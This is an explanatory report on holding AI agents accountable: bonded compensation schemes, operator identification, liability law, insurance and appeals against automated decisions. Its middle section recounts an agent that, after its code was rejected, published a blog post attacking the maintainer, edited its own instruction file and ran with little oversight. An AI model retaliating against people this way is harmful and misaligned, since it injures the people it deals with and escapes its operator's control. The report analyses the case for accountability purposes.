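Refunds and cancelled trades depend on somebody agreeing to reverse the transaction after it goes wrong. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, propose that the operator instead lock up money beforehand. Their system, Recourse, covers mistakes whose damage people can measure and limit in advance, such as deleting too many records from a database that has a backup.

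Before the agent may act, the operator registers a set of terms:

κ = (*a*, *x*, ρ, *L*, *P*, *B*, *S*, Δ)

Here *a* is the type of action, *x* the resources it may affect and ρ the recovery method. *L* is the kind of remaining loss the terms cover, and *P* is the rule for calculating the payment. *B* is the locked bond, *S* the evidence required and Δ the set of deadlines.

A claim then goes through these steps:

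1. The operator puts the bond into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases the money only according to its rules.
2. The operator's software admits an action only if the terms are complete and the bond covers the maximum payment on top of any open claims.
3. The agent acts, and a signed receipt records the state of the resource before and after.
4. If the action causes damage, the software tries to repair it first, for example by restoring a backup. A second receipt records what is still missing.
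5. The software calculates the payment from the receipts. If nobody challenges the claim in time, the smart contract pays, even if the operator objects.

An arbitrator decides claims when the evidence is weak or incomplete. A receipt from the company that hosts the database carries more weight than a receipt from the operator's own software, because the operator has a reason to understate the damage.

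Repairing first keeps the payment small. If *A* is the loss that remains after recovery, then

payment = min(*A*, *P*, *B*)

Suppose an agent causes $3,000 of damage and a backup restores $1,800 of it, so *A* is $1,200. If the payment rule caps the payment at $1,000 and the bond is $10,000, the customer receives $1,000 and loses the remaining $200.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the system on a simulated database with faults they had inserted. Compared with permission checks and local recovery alone, it reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 12.6 percentage points. One set of runs shows where such a reduction comes from, in artificial units of harm:

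| | Permission checks and local recovery | With the bond |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the actions that ran | 6,796 | 5,464 |
| Repaired | 1,796 | 1,796 |
| Paid from the bond | 0 | 1,198 |
| Uncompensated | 5,000 | 2,470 |

Uncompensated harm fell by 2,530 units in these runs, of which payments accounted for 1,198. The other 1,332, more than half, came from an ordinary advance check that refused actions that did not meet the terms.

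The blockchain itself did not reduce the loss either. In the same test, ordinary escrow, in which one company holds the money and pays claims, produced the same figures because it used the same payment rule. Escrow is simpler, but the blockchain version is useful when customers don't trust that company to pay.

The fees could also be a problem for small claims. At an assumed price for a busy network, an undisputed claim would cost about $278, or 28% of a $1,000 payment cap. At the much lower price the researchers measured on a test network, it would cost about six cents.

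A bond also has to be large enough to cover several failures at once. A bond ten times the payment cap covers ten full claims. In a simulation, a bond of this size covered bursts of eight failures but ran out at 16. This is a serious limit for agents built on the same model, because they may make the same mistake on the same day.

### When a challenge is worthwhile

The system pays undisputed claims automatically, so it relies on "watchers" to catch false ones. To challenge a claim, a watcher must put up a deposit of γ*b*, where *b* is the claimant's deposit. The watcher wins *b* if the challenge succeeds and loses γ*b* if it fails. Checking the claim costs *c* either way.

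If *p* is the chance that the challenge succeeds, its expected value is

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × γ*b* − *c*

Setting this to zero gives the chance at which a challenge breaks even:

*p*\* = (γ + *c*/*b*) ÷ (1 + γ)

Suppose both deposits are $100 and checking costs $10, so γ = 1 and *c*/*b* = 0.1. Then *p*\* = 1.1 ÷ 2 = 0.55, so a watcher should challenge only if the chance of winning is above 55%. Halving the challenger's deposit lowers the threshold to 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.40. This encourages more checking but also makes it cheaper to harass honest claimants.

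If checking a claim costs more than the claimant's deposit, *p*\* is above 1 and a challenge is never profitable. For example, a false claim with a $5 deposit would go unchallenged if checking it cost $10. In the simulation, the loss was about five times as high when nobody challenged inflated claims. An operator can raise the deposits, but this could deter honest customers with small losses. The operator could also pay someone to check claims, but this would restore some of the reliance on a trusted company that the system was meant to avoid.

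The test does not show how people would behave with real money at stake. The researchers wrote the rules, inserted the faults and ran the simulations. They also tried the software on local copies of a database, a code repository and a cloud service, but their own software produced the only receipts. Under their rules, those receipts would go to an arbitrator instead of triggering automatic payment.

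### Transfers nobody can reverse

Recourse excludes irreversible transfers, even if the terms cap the payment. The loss from a $500 transfer is easy to measure. But fraud is one likely difficulty, because a customer could have the agent send $500 to a friend, call it a mistake and collect another $500 from the bond.

Once the recipient's bank has accepted a wire transfer, the sender usually needs that bank's agreement to cancel it. If the recipient has withdrawn the money, the sender may have to go to court. No bank can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, so the sender usually depends on the recipient to return the money. The issuers of some stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money) can freeze tokens, but this helps only before the recipient exchanges them for something else.

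Agents could make such payments more common. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may choose new payment systems, including stablecoins, because the fees are lower. These systems may not offer chargebacks or other card-network protections, and it is uncertain how Regulation E applies to cryptocurrency. TimesLIVE's *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* (2026) reports a similar warning from the six banks that agents could steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. Both warnings come from banks, which compete with the new systems. Even so, a customer who saves $2 in fees could lose her only practical way to recover $180.

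When a transfer can't be reversed, the main protection has to come before the payment. Kiplinger recommends giving an agent a separate bank account with a limited balance, which caps the agent's spending as long as the account has no overdraft. The financial company OnePay offers similar "spend pockets", which limit what an agent can do.

A delay can also give the owner time to cancel a transfer before it becomes irreversible. For example, a wallet could hold payments to new recipients for 24 hours. Regular bills would still go through immediately, but the agent could not pay an unfamiliar seller the same day unless the owner checked the recipient and amount and approved the payment early.

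## Identifying who answers for an agent

A claim for damages requires a defendant. In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected its code, and neither he nor any other reader could tell who ran the agent.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. An agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, proposed a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he closed the proposal because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. He had also written up the task as practice for beginners.

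The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping. It posted the link under the rejected proposal with the comment "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog without reading his account.

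The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh contrasts the two cases in a later post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces under *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Readers knew whom to blame for the false quotations and could press for a correction, but had nobody to press about the agent.

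The agent was publicly active on GitHub day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that nobody was steering it the whole time, although someone could have stepped in for the hour or two it took to write the post.

### What the operator admitted

The operator came forward anonymously after six days. In a statement the AI Incident Database preserves, they called the agent a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. They said they had mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and had not ordered the attack or read it beforehand. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to act more professionally. They did not explain why they had left it running.

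The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. It included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" when right, but none to attack anyone. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent acted without direction or approval, 20% likely that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% likely that a person wrote it and pretended to be an agent. These are personal guesses, and nobody can verify the operator's account.

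He had few options. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account became inactive. He also asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record. In *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), an interview for an actuaries' magazine, he said he did not consider the post libellous. Even if it were, he would have had to subpoena GitHub for an email address and then Google for the identity of its owner. The database's entry, *Incident 1373*, lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

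### The four links in a claim

To hold someone responsible for what an agent did, an outsider needs four things:

| Link | What it establishes | In Shambaugh's case |
|---|---|---|
| A visible identifier | Which agent acted | An account name, and a website that said it was an agent |
| A record of the operator | Who runs that agent | Nothing public; GitHub and Google may have had an email trail |
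| A log of the action | What the agent did, and on whose instructions | Public GitHub activity; the operator held the rest |
| An operator within reach of a court | Who can be made to pay | No known name or address |

Only the first link was in place, and Shambaugh considers even that lucky, since another agent might not have said what it was. The third link lacked important information, because GitHub's records show when the agent published the attack but not whether the operator had messaged it first.

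Suing the platform instead would probably have failed, because Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users publish.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* summarises a workshop held by the institute, where participants warned of a "traceability crisis" as agents work across several companies' systems. They attributed the problem to ordinary record-keeping, which assumes that an identifiable human is behind each online action.

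### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system (an "instance") its own ID, much as each aircraft has a tail number. In the simplest case, an instance is one user's chat session. The ID combines a unique string of characters with a set of attributes, such as the system's safety certificates, its past incidents or the name of the company that runs it.

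Each instance has its own ID because two copies of the same model can behave very differently, depending on their instructions. If one instance starts others, their IDs can point back to it. An investigator who found one of 500 agents sending abusive messages could then trace it to the agent that created all 500.

An ID is useful only if people can trust it. The proposal considers three ways it could fail, each with an existing remedy:

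- **Someone alters the ID on its way to the recipient.** Encrypted connections, which most websites already use, prevent this.
- **Someone invents an ID and claims that a reputable company issued it.** The company can sign its IDs digitally, so that a forged one fails the check.
- **Someone attaches a genuine ID to a different agent.** Software can bind the ID to the particular message or file that the agent produced.

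People need more than an ID to find out who is responsible for an agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add a step called identity binding, in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to the agent or its actions. They compare this to car registration, where a witness sees only the number plate but the authorities can look up the owner. Bank accounts already work this way because banks check their customers' identities, but an account on a forum or code-hosting site often leads only to a pseudonym.

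The same paper points out that IDs need wide adoption to be useful, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes helps its owner even if nobody else has one. An operator who wants to stay hidden also has no reason to adopt an ID. The 2024 proposal therefore relies on incentives. For example, a payment service could limit how often agents without an ID make transactions, though Chan and colleagues think these agents should still have access.

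### Standards and disclosure

Engineers have started to build parts of this. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, is developing a way for automated visitors to sign their requests to websites. The site can then check which company's software made the request, but not which customer directed it. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents and asked for comments on how to identify and authorise them. *AICID* (2026) proposes identifiers modelled on those of human researchers for AI systems that write scientific papers, partly because readers who find misconduct in such a paper have no clear way to reach the responsible operator.

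These efforts serve different purposes and do not yet form one system. The agent keys in AP2 show that a particular agent may spend a particular user's money, and Singapore's framework asks organisations to link each agent to a person or department. Neither would help a stranger whom an agent insults on a blog find out who answers for it.

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found in *The AI Agent Index* that developers of agents already in use described their products' abilities in detail but gave limited information about safety. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers six categories of information about 30 widely used agents, including their legal terms, their autonomy and how they interact with other systems. Most developers still published little about safety testing, and most agents had no documented practice of telling outsiders that they were AI. The index records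 what companies have published, so an agent may identify itself more often than its documentation suggests.

### Tracing an agent through its model

Many agents depend on a model that another company hosts, and this leaves a record even if the agent has no ID. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that the victim can see what the agent did but not whose account it used, while the model's provider can see the account but not what happened outside its own systems. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the link to OpenAI became clear only when the two companies' separate investigations came together.

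Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, place distinctive content where the agent will read it. The agent passes the content to its model, so the model's provider can search a short period of its logs for that content and find the account running the agent. The provider could then warn the operator, suspend the account or preserve the evidence for a court. Investigators can already trace individual cases by hand, but Chocron and colleagues argue that this would be too slow if agents caused many incidents at once.

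MJ Rathbun stayed active for days after the attack, so there would have been time to try this. The operator said they had switched between models from several providers so that no single provider could see everything the agent was doing. The authority might therefore have had to ask each provider, which would have complicated the search, but one match could have been enough to find an account.

The method does not cover agents whose models run on the operator's own computers, and an account may be in a false name. It also requires providers to log what their customers' agents read, which may include private letters or medical records. The proposal limits searches to authorised requests within short periods and requires the provider to record each request.

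### Privacy and anonymous use

Some people have good reasons to use an agent without giving their name. An employee might use one to publish evidence of a safety problem at work, and a tenant might use one to ask other tenants about their landlord. If every agent displayed its operator's name, these people would lose protection they have when they write for themselves. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, so a US law that required names on everything an agent published could face a constitutional challenge.

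Identification can be kept private, however. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name and release it only to authorised parties, for purposes such as legal action. A website would see only that a real person was responsible for the agent. If MJ Rathbun had been registered this way, Shambaugh could have asked a court for the name without searching two companies' records.

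Much then depends on when the intermediary has to reveal a name. If a complaint is enough, the landlord can find out which tenant is organising the others. US courts already face this question with anonymous commenters. Many follow *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey decision that requires the claimant to try to notify the commenter and to produce evidence of a valid claim before the court orders anyone to reveal the name. The same test could apply to operators. It would protect the tenant, but judging by Shambaugh's view of the post, it would probably have protected MJ Rathbun's operator too.

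A register of operators would also be a target for thieves, and anyone who obtained a name lawfully could pass it on. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

The more an agent can do to other people, the more important it is to be able to identify its operator. An agent that only summarises its user's mail needs no public identity. One that makes payments, signs contracts or contacts large numbers of strangers should have an operator whom a court can find. An agent that publishes opinions falls between these cases, and the best compromise seems to be for an intermediary to hold the operator's name.

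### Companies that answer for their systems

When the company behind a system is known, courts have been fairly willing to hold it responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The decision does not bind other courts, and the passenger was a customer with a ticket, which put him in a stronger position than an outsider.

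In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says that he applied for over 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software, and that the software rejected him because of his race, age and disabilities. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense that they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country. Neither ruling decides whether the software discriminated. If the theory succeeds, people affected by a system could sue its supplier directly, even if a different company chose to use it.

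The law of agency fits less well when the agent is software. The American Law Institute (ALI), a body of judges, lawyers and academics whose summaries of the law influence US courts, notes in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* that a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense. An employer is normally liable for what an employee does at work, even if the employer was careful, but an operator is not automatically liable for what a program does. An outsider therefore usually has to show that the operator or the developer did something wrong.

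*Amazon v. Perplexity* is about whether a website can keep an agent out. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that the agent had the same rights as the customer who sent it. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which an appeals court soon put on hold. Forkast's *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously* reports that the court rejected the argument that an agent automatically inherits its user's authorisation, and describes the litigation as still active.

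If Amazon wins, websites will be able to turn away agents that won't identify themselves, which would give operators a reason to identify their agents that voluntary IDs don't provide. But a large shop could use the same right to exclude agents that send its customers to cheaper competitors. A rule that let websites reject unidentified agents, but not identified ones merely because they came from a rival, would keep most of the benefit.

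### Negligence or strict liability

Under negligence, an operator pays for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. MJ Rathbun's operator could be held liable even under negligence, because they told the agent not to ask before responding and left it running for six days after the attack. A more careful operator might escape liability under negligence, leaving the outsider who was harmed to bear the loss.

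Suppose an agent earns its owner $600 a year and causes outsiders an average of $2,000 in harm. A yearly check that courts would regard as reasonable care costs $500 and reduces the harm to $800.

| Rule | Owner's cost without the check | Owner's cost with the check | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, owner always identified | $2,000 | $500 | Buys the check and runs the agent |
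| Strict liability, owner always identified | $2,000 | $500 + $800 = $1,300 | Does not run the agent |
| Strict liability, owner identified in a quarter of cases | $500 | $500 + $200 = $700 | Runs the agent without the check |

Under a negligence rule, the owner buys the check, but the agent still does more harm than it earns. Under strict liability, the owner stops using the agent, as long as victims can find the owner. If they find the owner only a quarter of the time, strict liability produces the worst result in the table. In this example, the check is worth buying for the owner only if the chance of being identified is above 42% ($500 ÷ $1,200).

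Supporters of strict liability add that outsiders can rarely prove carelessness, because the evidence is in the operator's logs, and that nobody yet knows what reasonable care for an agent involves. Critics reply that strict liability would deter people from deploying useful agents as well as harmful ones, and would fall hardest on individuals and small firms. It is also a limited remedy for attacks like the one on Shambaugh, because the US Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability for defamation without some fault by the publisher.

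In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) reaches a result close to strict liability through a different argument. He argues that whoever accepts a model's output and acts on it is responsible for doing so. The agent's owner is therefore ultimately responsible, though negligent policies elsewhere in the chain could still shift the blame. This is one researcher's theory of cause and effect, not a statement of current law, and he says little about how to divide a loss when the developer, the model's provider and the owner all contributed.

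The EU imposes strict liability for defective products, and its revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not damage to someone's reputation or purely financial loss. They exempt free open-source software supplied outside a business. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI.

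In the US, the American Law Institute (ALI) is working on principles for civil liability for AI. Mark Geistfeld, the law professor who leads the project, discussed it in a May 2026 podcast, according to the National Law Review. Such principles are recommendations, so they will matter only as far as courts and legislatures adopt them.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Winning a claim is of little use if the operator can't pay. Liability insurance would help, but some insurers are withdrawing coverage for this risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from a business's general liability policy. A company whose agent published an attack like MJ Rathbun's could therefore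 be uninsured. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay for claims if an AI system performs worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests agents against its own safety standard before insuring them. A business that runs agents therefore needs to check its existing policies for exclusions and may have to buy separate cover, which an anonymous hobbyist is unlikely to buy.

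Shambaugh told Weiss that insurers would find this risk hard to measure without legal rules on who is responsible. Insurers also need records of past losses to set prices, and an incident with no known operator produces no claim to record. Car insurance avoids this problem because the law requires both a number plate and a policy. Lawmakers could likewise require an identifier and insurance for agents that spend money or contact the public, but only where a website, bank or model provider can check for them.

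## Appeals against automated refusals and exclusions

When an insurer refuses a claim or a platform closes an account, the person affected usually knows which company did it and often wants a different decision more than compensation. An appeal is a request for review by someone who can change the decision. It matters most for outsiders, who have no control over the software.

### What an appeal needs

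Suppose a bank's agent blocks a customer's card while she is abroad, because a hotel payment looked unusual. An appeal will help her only if it has these elements:

- **Notice:** the bank tells her immediately that it has blocked the card. Otherwise she finds out at a ticket machine.
- **Reasons:** the bank names the payment that caused the block. She cannot answer "unusual activity", but she can answer "€900 to a hotel in Lisbon" by sending her booking.
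- **Deadlines:** she has enough time to reply, and the bank has to decide quickly. A careful review that takes six weeks will not get her home.
- **A reviewer with power to reverse the decision:** the person who reads her booking can unblock the card.
- **A rule for the meantime:** the bank has decided in advance whether the card stays blocked during the review.

The last element involves a trade-off. Let *p* be the chance that the block is a mistake, *H* the harm that waiting would do to the customer, and *F* what the bank would lose by lifting a correct block. Lifting the block during the review does more good than harm if

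*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If 80% of such blocks are mistakes, waiting costs the customer $200, and a thief could spend $1,500, then the expected harm from keeping the card blocked is 0.8 × $200 = $160, and the expected loss from unblocking it is 0.2 × $1,500 = $300. The card should therefore stay blocked. But the bank could let her spend up to $150 until it has decided. Even if this spares her only half of the harm, the expected benefit is 0.8 × $100 = $80, and the expected loss is at most 0.2 × $150 = $30. A low limit can therefore make it worth lifting part of a restriction before anyone has reviewed it.

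US courts weigh similar interests when a government takes something away. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because the recipient might have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let officials stop disability payments before holding a hearing. Both rulings apply to governments and do not bind banks or platforms.

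### The laws compared

By late 2026, some of the main laws were in force and others had start dates in 2027.

| Law | What it covers, and from when | Notice and reasons | Time limits | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Serious decisions made solely by software; since May 2018 | Meaningful information about the logic involved | One month to answer a request, or three if it is complex | A person must intervene on request |
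| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Serious decisions without meaningful human involvement; since 5 February 2026 | Information about the decision | Generally as in the EU | A person must intervene on request |
| EU: Digital Services Act (DSA), Articles 17, 20 and 21 | Platforms' decisions about posts and accounts; since February 2024, earlier for the largest platforms | Specific reasons, and whether software was involved | Six months for the user to complain; 90 days for an outside body to decide, or 180 in complex cases | Platform staff, then an outside body whose decisions are not binding |
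| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Serious decisions based on high-risk AI; probably from December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | None |
| California: privacy agency's rules | Decisions about jobs, credit, housing, education and health care without human involvement; from 1 January 2027 | Notice before use; an explanation on request | 45 days to explain, or 90 with an extension | A person who can overturn the decision, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out |
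| California: Senate Bill 947 | Firing and disciplining employees; from 1 July 2027 | Written notice with the decision; a description of the data on request | None for an appeal | A person must corroborate the output before the employer uses it |
| Colorado: Senate Bill 26-189 | Decisions about jobs, credit, housing, insurance and similar matters that software materially influenced; from 1 January 2027 | The software's role, within 30 days | 45 days to complete a review, under draft rules | A trained person who can override the decision, if a review is commercially reasonable |

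None of these laws generally suspends a decision while someone appeals. SB 947 comes closest, because the human check has to happen first.

Several of these laws do little for the customer with the blocked card. Colorado's law excludes fraud prevention, and the AI Act's list of high-risk systems leaves out systems that detect financial fraud. EU payment law is more useful to her. Her bank must tell her about the block and the reasons for it, unless that would compromise security, and must unblock or replace the card once the reasons no longer apply. But if she complains, the bank generally has 15 business days to reply.

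### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions that are made "solely" by software and have legal or similarly significant effects. It permits such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

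EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which left a gap where one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender could say that its employee made the decision, the agency could say that the lender did, and the woman could not contest the calculation that determined the outcome. The same reasoning could apply where one company's agent rates customers and another's turns them away.

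The court's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of February 2025 concerned a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. For example, the company could tell her that it would have accepted her with one fewer unpaid bill. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh her interest against the company's.

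In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the contract exception in Article 22 easier to use, so that a company could rely on it even if a person could have made the decision. Britain has already gone further with the Data (Use and Access) Act, which lets organisations make most serious decisions by software alone on almost any legal basis, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention. The Act therefore shifts protection from before the decision to after it, which makes the quality of appeals more important.

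Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation but not to a review. It covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. People probably cannot rely on it before the postponed rules for those systems take effect in December 2027.

### American rules on jobs and other opportunities

California's privacy rules let people opt out of some automated decisions. A business can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a qualified person with authority to overturn the decision. This gives businesses a reason to set up appeals, but people lose the option of having a person decide from the start.

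Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) explains that employers may not rely solely on software to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person has to corroborate the output with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The law does not define "primarily", so employers and employees will probably have to argue about its meaning in court.

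According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the notice must tell the employee that the employer relied primarily on software, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact. The legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists penalties of $500 per violation but no right of appeal. An employee who thinks the reviewer was wrong can therefore ask for information, but the employer does not have to reconsider the decision.

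The law is also narrower than its predecessor, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025 and called "overly broad" in its restrictions (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. The new law covers none of these, so it does not help a rejected applicant or a delivery driver who works as a contractor.

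Colorado's 2026 AI law lets a person who receives an adverse decision correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review". According to Holland & Knight (2026), the reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The law replaced the state's 2024 AI act in May 2026 and will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

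The right to a review depends on whether the review is commercially reasonable. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) describes draft rules from 6 October under which the factors would include the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the cost of the review and the size of the business. Businesses would generally have to offer a review if the decision caused a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as food or shelter. They would have ten days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to finish the review. Someone refused a flat could win a review after six weeks and still have nowhere to live because the flat had gone to another tenant.

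The October draft also dropped an explicit requirement to state the "principal reasons" for the decision, though businesses would still have to describe the software's role and answer requests for more information. Under these rules, an applicant might learn that software ranked her low without learning why, which would make it harder for her to know what evidence to send.

The rules were still in dispute after a hearing on 26 October. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants asked whether a review is meaningful because of its quality and independence or because it changes the result. Quality is the better test, since a reviewer who confirms a correct refusal has done the job. Enforcement is also weak, because only the attorney general can enforce these duties and must first give the business 60 days to correct any violation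 that can be fixed, according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

### How often appeals succeed

Two large sets of figures, one on US health insurance and one on social media in the EU, show how often appeals change a decision. Both include many decisions that people made without AI, and neither reports results for automated decisions separately, so they are not evidence of AI's error rate.

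Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans for Americans who qualify for Medicare, mostly those aged 65 and over. Doctors often have to ask the insurer to approve a treatment in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from a health policy research organisation, reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. The share of all refusals that appeals corrected was therefore

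0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 0.093, or about 9%

Of every 1,000 refusals, 115 led to an appeal and 93 ended in a reversal. The other 885 went unchallenged.

In 2025, six large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). This may not be a real decline from the earlier 80.7%, because the new figure covers fewer insurers and leaves out urgent requests. The insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can repeat the 9% calculation for 2025.

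The DSA requires social media platforms to give reasons when they restrict a post or an account and to run a free complaints system. Over about two years, users contested 165 million decisions directly with platforms, which reversed about 30% of them, according to European Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026).

Users can also go to an independent dispute body. The platform pays most of the cost. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers over 10,200 decisions that one such body made between April 2025 and March 2026:

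| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The body reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| The body reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| The platform did not supply the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Counting every decision in the user's favour gives a success rate of 88%, but the rate was 59% among cases in which the body reviewed the content. That 59% also includes many users who wanted a platform to remove someone else's post. When a platform had removed the user's own post, the body disagreed with the platform in 52% of reviewed cases.

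The results for suspended accounts are worse. The body accepted more than 5,000 disputes about them but received enough material to review fewer than 150 of them, and it disagreed with the platform in 35% of those it reviewed. Most of the other users either won by default, a procedural decision that the platform is free to ignore, or were still waiting. The body took 65 days on average to reach a decision, which is a long time for someone who earns a living through the account.

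*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the reports of several dispute bodies and shows why winning an appeal may not change the outcome. At one body, User Rights, the final result matched the body's view in nearly 90% of cases involving TikTok but only about 13% of those involving Meta's platforms. Two of the article's authors work for User Rights, which has an interest in platforms taking its decisions seriously. Even so, the large difference between platforms suggests that reports on appeals should count restored accounts as well as favourable decisions.

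### The people who never appeal

The 80.7% reversal rate covers only refusals that people chose to appeal, so applying it to every refusal does not show that insurers wrongly refused 3.3 million requests in 2024. A patient is more likely to appeal if her doctor thinks the refusal is absurd and offers to write a letter, and she may not bother if she suspects that the insurer is right. In that case, a smaller share of the refusals that nobody appealed would be mistakes.

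People with a strong case may give up because they are very ill, do not speak English well or have no one to help them. A reversal does not prove that the first decision was careless. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document, which the appeal then supplied.

If *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal, *r* the reversal rate on appeal, and *q* the share of the remaining refusals that a reviewer would reverse, then

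share a reviewer would reverse = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

The appeal figures give *a* and *r* but not *q*. The answer for 2024 would be about 9% if *q* were zero and about 98% if *q* were 100%.

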